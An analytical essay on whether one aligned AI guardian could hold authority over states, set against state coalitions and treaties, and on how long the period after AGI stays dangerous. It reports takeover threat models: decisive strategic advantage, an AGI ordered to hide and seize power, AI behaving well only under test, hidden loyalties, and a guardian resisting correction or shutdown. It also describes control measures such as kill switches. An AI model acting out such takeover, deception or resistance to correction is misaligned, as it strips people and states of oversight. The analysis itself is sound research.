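# A single aligned AI with authority over states, and how long the years after AGI would stay dangerous

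## What the two questions mean

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, a guardian is an AI system with the power and the mandate to stop certain actions anywhere in the world, even against a state's will. These are the few actions that could end civilisation, such as releasing an engineered pathogen or building a second AI that nobody controls. Some writers think that only a single guardian, trusted by every major power, could keep the world safe once the technology for such actions becomes cheap. Others would leave the final decision to a coalition of states, keep power divided among many states and AI systems, or halt AI development before anyone has to choose.

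The dispute is over whether a single AI guardian could hold authority over governments safely and with the acceptance of rivals, and how long the world would stay unusually dangerous after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The longer the danger lasts, the more risk is worth accepting to end it, and a guardian would be a very large risk.

### The basic terms

AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled humans do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every domain. A guardian able to overrule a nuclear power would probably have to be superintelligent, or consist of a very large number of AGIs working together. The weapons it is meant to stop might come before such a guardian, since AGI alone could let a small group do the work of a big research programme.

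An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts on the goals and limits its makers meant it to have, including when nobody is watching, since a system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. This definition doesn't specify whose goals they are or require them to be good. An AI that faithfully helped one government subdue all the others would be aligned if its makers intended this.

Sovereignty is a state's final authority over what happens on its territory. States often give parts of it to trade courts and arms inspectors, but only by consent, which they can usually withdraw. The nearest thing to a higher authority is the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions on a country or authorise force against it over that country's objections. Any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the Council cannot use these powers against the states with the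 largest nuclear arsenals. A guardian would have to bind those states too, because their governments are the most capable of building what it is meant to prevent.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A catastrophe that destroys much of civilisation but leaves survivors who could rebuild is a setback, not an existential catastrophe. The hazard rate is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. The dangerous period is the run of years in which that rate is unusually high. Everyone in the debate hopes to reach existential security, a state in which the risk is very low and will stay low.

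### A singleton need not be an AI or a tyranny

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site, uses a looser definition, under which humanity as a whole has to behave roughly like one coherent agent.

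Many arrangements could count as a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom also describes one with no central body, based on a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. If enough people adopt the code and can reliably detect cheats, holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads until everyone follows it. The result is a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world.

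A singleton doesn't have to be uniform either. It could contain many different people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could set its goals through elected representatives. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as basic security. Supporters of a guardian want something close to this.

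A guardian with a narrow mandate would very likely still be a singleton, even if it left taxes and borders alone, because Bostrom defines the term by what a system is able to do. A system that can stop any government from building a weapon or from removing the system itself could very likely set taxes too. The narrow mandate restricts how the system uses its power, and that restriction is only as reliable as the system's alignment.

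By the same reasoning, a coalition of states strong enough to enforce its rules on everybody indefinitely would also be a singleton. Supporters of a guardian and supporters of such a coalition therefore disagree largely about who should hold the highest authority, while those who favour divided power object to having a highest authority at all.

According to Bostrom, all singletons could solve global coordination problems, especially arms races. The drawback is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it, people emigrate, foreign ideas spread, better-run countries serve as models for reform, and sometimes a neighbour invades. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanently stable.

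He nonetheless thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is the growth of political organization from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. That seems weak support for the final step, because at every earlier stage the larger unit still had competitors outside it, and a singleton by definition would have none within reach.

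### Four conditions in one phrase

"A trusted AI that can override states" packs together four conditions, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. The AI is aligned.
2. Rival states have good reason to believe that it is aligned.
3. It has enough power to enforce its mandate.
4. It stays in place without freezing errors.

The word "trusted" can mean either that an AI is aligned or that governments believe it is. A perfectly aligned system built in California might look to the Chinese government exactly like one with a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to serve someone other than its declared principals. China would then have good reason to resist a system that would not harm it. It would be worse if every government trusted a misaligned guardian, because they would all lower their defences against it.

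The more power a guardian has, the harder it is for rival states to trust it. To enforce anything against a nuclear state, the guardian would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A rival that wrongly trusted such a guardian could permanently lose its independence, whereas one that wrongly trusted a weak inspector would lose a weapons programme.

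Suppose a government secretly develops a banned virus in a military laboratory that it describes as a vaccine plant. An AI that only advises might notice odd purchases of equipment and warn other governments, which would then argue, impose sanctions or do nothing. An AI that monitors would also have standing access, by agreement, to laboratory records and shipping data, and a duty to publish what it finds. Its position would be roughly that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can report a suspicious centrifuge but cannot switch it off. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Whether the AI advises or monitors, states still decide whether to act.

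A guardian would make that decision itself. It would have to find the laboratory despite the government's efforts to hide it, conclude that it was making a weapon, and stop the work, perhaps by disabling machines remotely, cutting the power or blocking deliveries. If that failed, it would send robots or soldiers to seize the virus. The government might order its army to resist, and the guardian would need either to win or to have made resistance pointless beforehand. Overriding sovereignty would mean doing all this without asking for the state's consent at the time or giving it a veto, even if it had signed a founding treaty years earlier.

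Suppose the vaccine plant was real, and the guardian has used force to destroy a country's medicine supply. Somebody needs the standing to prove the mistake and have it corrected. A corrigible system, one willing to let those with the authority correct, change or shut it down, would yield to a valid ruling. But a guilty government would lodge the same appeal as an innocent one. If the guardian yields too easily, the next bomb-maker can talk it out of acting or have it switched off, but if it yields to nobody, its errors lead to lock-in, where some feature of society is fixed for a very long time.

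### Why the length of the danger matters

Installing a guardian takes a large risk all at once. The guardian's alignment might fail, a rival might start a war to prevent its installation, or its mandate might contain a grave error that nobody could later reverse. Leaving states in charge avoids that risk but carries a smaller one every year.

Yearly risks accumulate. At an invented hazard rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 2.5% over five years and about 22% over fifty. A guardian that carried a one-off risk of 10% and then removed the danger would therefore raise the total risk if the danger would otherwise last five years, but lower it if the danger would last fifty. The real choice is less simple, because some hazard would remain under a guardian, the yearly rate would change, and a few more years of research might make the guardian itself much safer. Still, someone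 who expects the danger to pass quickly has little reason to want a guardian. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some technologies would by default destroy the civilisation that discovers them, and anyone who accepts it should expect a danger that won't end by itself.

### Where AI stands, and when AGI might arrive

In late 2026 AI has begun to speed up its own development, though people still direct the work. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR, an independent research organisation, produced after an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI (The Indian Express, *How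 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two new models, on 17 November, twelve days after METR published. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the company's statement that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, is its first external release to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the level just below Critical, the highest in OpenAI's scheme. His *AI #196* reports that by the end of the month critics were accusing Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied at length.

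Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on the change. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer.

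The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is at the slow end. It is the June 2026 instalment of a regular survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of such forecasts, gives the panel's median year for AGI as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, falls in between. At the start of the year it gave an even chance of AGI by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), and by late July its own question list showed October 2032.

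Loose definitions explain some disagreements of this sort. As Lee points out, the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. But loose definitions don't explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. The survey's AGI must outperform a top-decile professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The AI Futures Project's white-collar automator must beat top experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher bar except on price, yet the group gives it a substantial chance of arriving more than two decades sooner.

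Recent track records count against the slowest forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, these were mostly forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, and forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now have been right.

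Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that this gap between tests and practice is widening. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark extrapolations imply. He uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's mostly concern different companies and may both be sound. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that every group had shortened its estimates and that none looked especially reliable.

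All these dates concern when the dangerous period might begin, not how long it would last. With a later start, more could be ready by then. 2050 is 23 years after 2027, and it took the same time to get from the first atomic bomb to the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

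## The case for one AI guardian

People who want a guardian usually start from the fear that the dangerous period won't end by itself. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings and moderate harms). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful about what to draw.

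### Why the world might be vulnerable

A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and other physicists would have found the method eventually. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments might have responded to the loss of a few cities by confiscating the world's glass and raiding private homes to look for more.

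The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody abhors.
2. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
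3. People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Many such events would be temporary setbacks, whereas a guardian that went wrong might do permanent harm. So even a proof that the world is vulnerable in this sense wouldn't show that a guardian is worth an existential risk.

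Nuclear weapons that are easy to make are his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which too many people gain the power to cause mass destruction. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, about 8,000 people worldwide would do so. A weapon that is somewhat harder to make could still end civilisation if it were destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

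People with ordinary motives can also cause a catastrophe. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something catastrophic. For example, if missile submarines had been easy to find during the Cold War, each superpower could have hoped to survive by striking first, and each would have known that the other was thinking the same. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in this category because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and giving up its lead. In a Type-2b vulnerability, millions of people each profit from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined damage is catastrophic, as it would be if global warming were much worse.

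A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that well-coordinated people would still choose to use. In 1954 American scientists expected 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one lithium isotope would add nothing to the explosion. Better cooperation doesn't help against mistakes like this. A misaligned guardian that every government had welcomed would itself be a Type-0 catastrophe.

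Bostrom considers four possible solutions. One is to stop all technological development, but this would require halting invention nearly everywhere, and he would count the resulting stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Another is for governments to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this would only delay disaster if destruction stays easier than defence.

Changing people's motives would do little to protect against weapons that are easy to make. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing user or a hundred thousand, so halving the number of willing users helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If that threshold could fall anywhere across three to six powers of ten, a halving covers 5–10% of the range (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which fits Bostrom's guess that it would remove 5–10% of the risk.

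That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Because punishment doesn't deter everyone, the police would have to stop some people before they act. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. But domestic policing doesn't stop a state that wants to strike first, and if one country refused to monitor its citizens, a pathogen released there could kill people everywhere. Bostrom therefore thinks some vulnerabilities also require a global authority that can compel states.

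He also does not think it is safe to wait until the danger is obvious. The nuclear danger was obvious throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, and the threat of nuclear war remains. A surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. One could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes this might make oppression more likely, since a later government could turn it on.

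Bostrom does not recommend any of this. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he claims only to have found one weighty reason for stronger policing and governance. His argument also doesn't require an AI in charge, since human officers run his panopticon and a dominant superpower could in theory provide the governance. The case for an AI guardian needs further premises, which Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had set out eight years earlier.

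### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes a machine that would keep humanity safe while people work out how to bring about a good Singularity, the transformation of the world by vastly superhuman intelligence. The nanny would be only mildly superhuman by his standards, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, both online and physical, and would control a huge number of robots and much of the world's automated machinery. It would choose its actions by calculating which of them best served an explicit set of goals. He lists seven:

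1. A strong inhibition against changing its own goals.
2. A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
3. A mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of ordinary goods.
5. A mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
6. A strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand.
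7. A mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

This goes well beyond the narrow guardian that only stops a few catastrophic actions. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because nannies leave once the children have grown up. He admits that 200 years is somewhat arbitrary. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that would delay the Singularity forever.

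His argument has five premises. The first is that halting the advance of technology is not feasible. The second is that individuals and groups will be able to do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money. The third is that humans will become less able to monitor what others are developing and to intervene. The fourth is that a nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably produce a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long freeze on new technology would be bad.

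The first three premises are close to Bostrom's reasoning and could equally support a world police force with human commanders. Goertzel prefers a machine partly because government regulators are too slow to keep up with technology. He also argues that power corrupts people because of human psychology, so an AI built to pursue fixed goals would have no reason to become a selfish dictator. If he is right, such an AI would have an advantage over any human institution with the same powers.

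The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If it is false, anyone who could safely build a nanny could also build the benevolent superintelligence that was supposed to come after it. The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that having a nanny would be less dangerous than doing without one. Goertzel accepts that this is the real test but never tries to estimate the two risks.

One objection is that a nanny would need a world government, and he answers that it would, "sort of". One party could install the nanny without asking anybody else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do now. He expects governments to cooperate once their leaders see how grave the risks are, but Bostrom's account of the Cold War is good evidence against this.

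He has more trouble with the objection that nobody can specify the goals precisely. He calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and his remedy is the seventh goal, open-mindedness. But the nanny might misread that goal too, and then reject every correction while meeting its own standard of open-mindedness. He answers only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over.

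### Whether a nanny would be easier to align

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the fourth premise. According to *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, they argued that making a nanny safe means solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a "Friendly AI", the older term for a superintelligence that reliably benefits humanity. Althaus (2011) shared the proposal on LessWrong in *LINK*, where the commenter Vladimir Nesov said that a nanny seemed even harder to make than a Friendly AI, because its makers would face all the usual difficulties and also have to get it to carry out one particular wish.

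The list of goals largely supports them. The sixth goal requires the nanny to predict what billions of people would think of actions they have never heard of, and the fourth requires it to know what counts as an involuntary death. Goertzel's best reply is that a Friendly AI must keep its goals intact while it repeatedly redesigns itself, whereas a nanny is forbidden to redesign itself. This removes one very hard problem but leaves the problem of giving the machine the right goals in the first place.

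Goertzel acknowledges that the difficulty depends on the AI's design. He expected the first AGIs to have explicitly written goals, like the OpenCog system he was working on, and thought it would be much harder to make a nanny out of a system whose inner workings its designers barely understood. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that acquire their dispositions in training, and researchers understand only a small part of what goes on inside them. By his own standard, his fourth premise is weaker now than it was in 2011.

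He also dismisses Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. He reads it as an evolutionary argument that applies only to systems competing with rivals of roughly equal strength. That is doubtful, because resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, with or without rivals. The nanny's fifth goal is to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and a method of switching it off could easily count as one.

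The existential-risk researcher Alexey Turchin accepts that the world needs something like a nanny but thinks a superintelligent one would be too hard to control. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) point out that most safety research concerns a single AI, and that even aligning that AI perfectly would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. They sort global solutions into four groups: have no advanced AI, let the first superintelligent AI prevent all others, balance many AIs against one another, or merge humans with AI.

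Turchin himself proposes an AI police, a worldwide surveillance system that looks for people building dangerous AI and stops them. It would run on narrow AI, programs that are good at particular tasks but have no general intelligence. A narrow system has no plans of its own to conceal, so most of the alignment problem disappears. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes another variant, in which the guardian is a digital copy of a human mind, on the grounds that it would differ less from humans than an artificial superintelligence would.

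An AI police would still need enough power to act in countries that don't want it there. Turchin and colleagues mention international collaboration as one source of that power. They also list a route in which a nuclear-armed state uses narrow AI to strengthen its ability to strike first and unites the world before superintelligence arrives. As in Bostrom's submarine example, a rival that saw the advantage coming would have a strong reason to attack before it was complete. A narrow system would also serve whoever controlled it, which makes the political problem harder.

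### One decisive act

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, developed a proposal that requires less of the AI. The first people to build AGI would align it only well enough to do one limited task that would stop anyone else from building an uncontrolled AGI. This would end the dangerous period, which MIRI calls the acute risk period, and give humanity time to work on the harder problems.

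Such a task is called a pivotal act, a single act large enough to put the world on a safer course. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains that the definition is deliberately narrow because, when an achievement matters less than people hoped, its supporters are tempted to argue that it still helps indirectly. An AI that could only prove theorems wouldn't qualify, because its advances in mathematics would be one contribution among very many.

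In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) reports that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI company to stop other AGI projects by force. As he reconstructs their argument, AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first group with a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he thinks the world, not one group, would be letting the others continue. He rejects the conclusion because a company could show its alarming capabilities to influential outsiders and help governments regulate.

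He also thinks that merely planning such an act does harm, years before anyone could carry it out. Departing employees would tell rival companies, which would fear an attack, race harder and take more risks. Inside the company, colleagues would suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Once the team had a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

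Critch thinks humanity should have a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, and one of his examples of an emergency is an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. Shutting down that nation's AI amounts to overriding a state. He objects to letting AI companies plan this, not to the capability itself.

One commenter answered that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even though everybody understands plagues and no giant industry depends on the work. Regulating AI should therefore be harder. The commenter also thought that aiming for a unilateral act would raise the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for the hostility it would provoke, but gave no calculation. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred, so even if the unilateral route were certain to succeed, the cooperative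 one would have at most a 1% chance.

Another participant asked what the team would do the day after the pivotal act. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the destroyed factories unless something stopped them. Any act that worked would therefore make the team "an AGI-powered world government", which seemed no easier to create safely than a fully benevolent AI. In other words, a pivotal act needs a guardian to make it last, so it loses most of the advantage of a limited task.

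In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change in many steps. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a distributed network physically shuts down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would control this network, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the plan sounded gentler than a pivotal act only because it was vaguer. His criticism seems fair, and it applies to any plan for worldwide enforcement that doesn't specify the enforcer.

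A longer reply in the same discussion distinguished two meanings of "safer". A cautious project is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but a catastrophe may still follow if a less cautious project reaches AGI first. That matters most to people who think disaster is nearly certain by default. Another commenter, who expected more gradual change, gave only a 2–5% chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution. MIRI has since turned to campaigning for an international halt.

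### Many obedient AGIs

Solving alignment might not remove the need for a guardian, even if every powerful AI then did as it was told. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) argues that the trouble could start at that point. He says the first AGIs will probably follow the orders of whoever runs them, both because that is easier to achieve than giving an AI good values and because the people in charge of AGI projects like power.

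The owners of the first AGI probably won't stop others from building their own. If AI progress is fairly slow, Herd reasons, the first AGI won't be strong enough to do so safely, and an attempt might escalate to nuclear war. Its owners may also lose their nerve. More and more people would then control self-improving AGIs, until somebody ordered one to hide, grow stronger and take over.

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would gain from cooperating. When people play repeatedly, fear of retaliation can keep them cooperating. Here, the first successful attack ends the game, and the number of players keeps growing. If each controller had a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 5% with five controllers and 63%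 with a hundred.

One commenter found a tension in the argument. If whoever attacks first wins, the first AGI's owners could stop all the others, and if they are too weak to do that, a later attacker should fail too. Herd replied that an attack could be possible but bloody, so decent people may keep putting it off until the worst person does it. This resolves the tension, but it doesn't show that attackers would have so large an advantage. Another commenter doubted that they would outside biotechnology. A third expected the AGIs to warn their owners that a winner-takes-all contest would probably end in disaster.

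Herd offers some counterarguments of his own. Nuclear deterrence has held so far, though with only nine nuclear states, and a loose coalition of AGIs and their owners might keep watch on everyone else. After the discussion he concluded that the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first leaders to talk politics with a superhuman AGI will be frightened enough to declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely, and use their AGIs to enforce it with as little force as possible. They would use the moratorium to build the guardian, a superintelligence with good values and its own authority.

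## The case for a coalition or treaty of states that keeps authority over the AI

Herd's hopeful scenario still ends with a superintelligence that has authority of its own. The rival view is that states should keep the final decision and AI should only carry out what they agree on. An AI under a treaty might be just as powerful as a guardian, but it would stop if the states disagreed with it, whereas a guardian would go ahead.

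People who want states in charge disagree about what the states should do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that halts dangerous AI development, while *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI. The research organisation Forethought has gone furthest in working out who would hold power after a coalition had built AGI. Its argument starts from *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

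### How an AGI project could become a government

If alignment is achievable, whoever builds the first AGI must decide whom it should obey. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board final authority, including the power to change the AI's written principles. The board would then control the AGI and every later system the project built.

If an intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless outsiders intervene in time. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could still hand power back, for instance by publishing the model, but only if its members chose to. The project would be a world government in practice, even if its founders had only meant to run a research programme.

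The conclusion depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the intelligence explosion is, and MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule out the extreme case. It also depends on who runs the AI project. A private company is the least likely to rule the world, because its own government can monitor it and seize it by force. A single government's project does not face that check, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold chip-making equipment, until they received a copy of the model.

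A consortium of governments would also escape most of these outside checks. It would have more military power and fewer adversaries, and it could contain the whole supply chain for advanced chips. So the kind of project that MacAskill and Hadshar favour is also the kind most likely to become a world government. They rely on its members to restrain one another.

### What kind of project they favour

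Their recommendations rest on the idea that the project's rules could become a constitution for the world. They want governments to lead the project because corporate boards weren't designed to govern political power. A company's AGI would probably obey the chief executive, or a board that the chief executive could outwit or ignore. They also expect that the host country's government would eventually take over a private project, in haste and without foreign partners.

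They prefer several governments to one because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The governments should be democracies, under an explicitly interim agreement that expires after a set number of years. Nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and people could design a better one later with AGI's help.

Each country's voting weight should be fixed in advance. If every person had one vote, a country could seize control by growing its population, and after AGI it might do so very quickly with digital citizens or artificial wombs. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But fixed weights could also become badly disproportionate as populations change.

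Finally, countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) call these implications "weakly held". They ask which features become more attractive if a world government is a real possibility, and don't claim that the features are desirable overall. In a footnote to the EA Forum version, they warn that government leadership might concentrate power even more, or make a takeover by misaligned AI more likely if officials handle the risk less competently than companies do. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished research that the organisation doesn't plan to continue.

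### Testing the numbers

Three calculations support the preference for a coalition of democracies.

One argument is that moral diversity, which the authors value because it makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful, grows mostly in the early steps. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This arithmetic holds for the eight countries they consider most likely to join (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia), which have roughly 750 million people, about an eleventh of humanity.

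But counting in orders of magnitude assumes that each tenfold increase is worth the same. By that measure, an oligarchy of 10,000 people would be halfway between a dictatorship and a democracy of 100 million citizens, which is hard to believe. Diminishing returns are plausible if newcomers mostly repeat views the coalition already contains, but here they would often bring new ones, since these eight countries contain few of the world's Hindus and Muslims, for example. And if what matters is having a say over one's own fate, the last step is by far the largest, because it brings in more than 7 billion people.

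MacAskill and Hadshar report that 64% of people across 24 countries called rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, against 31% in the likely coalition. They infer that global democracy might raise the risk of authoritarianism, but the figures are less reliable than they look. In the underlying survey, Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), the median for all 24 countries is also 31%, and national results range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

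The 64% is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the surveyed countries, and if the figure is weighted this way, the other 23 countries together average only about 49%. Weighting by population is reasonable if the alternative is one vote per person worldwide. The resulting figure is much less informative about a global body with votes weighted by country, the kind of voting the authors prefer.

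Pew's question was also about national government, not world government, and respondents counted as supporters if they approved of either military rule or a leader unchecked by parliament and courts. Many people who approve of one of these also approve of representative democracy. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anybody proposed replacing it. The share who did was highest in Greece, Israel and Spain, at 1%. The survey gives some reason to worry about a global electorate, but less than the gap between 64% and 31% suggests.

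A third calculation, in another footnote, assumes that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses and that all the members must conspire to make the project autocratic. With four members, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This treats the leaders as independent. If there is instead a 5% chance of a crisis that raises each leader's probability to 70% (both figures are invented), the overall chance is about 1.4%, more than eight times as high. A commenter on the forum gave a good reason to expect such correlation: people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so one movement might try to win power in every member country.

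### A concrete design

The calculation about leaders also assumes that no member can take over alone. That depends on the voting rules, which MacAskill sets out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. He leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later.

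The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, including what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release the model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept less control, and he thinks limits on a few crucial decisions would remove much of the danger of a dictatorship.

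Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds would have to agree to unlock them. These measures would make a sudden American takeover harder, but they would be much weaker if the American government had secretly disabled the switches or copied the weights while the model was running.

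Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive cheap access to the AI, a share of the project's equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would be shut out of AI-related trade. China could give up its frontier programme and rely on the promise, or keep the programme and be excluded. Its leaders would want far more than a promise if they believed the argument about decisive strategic advantage.

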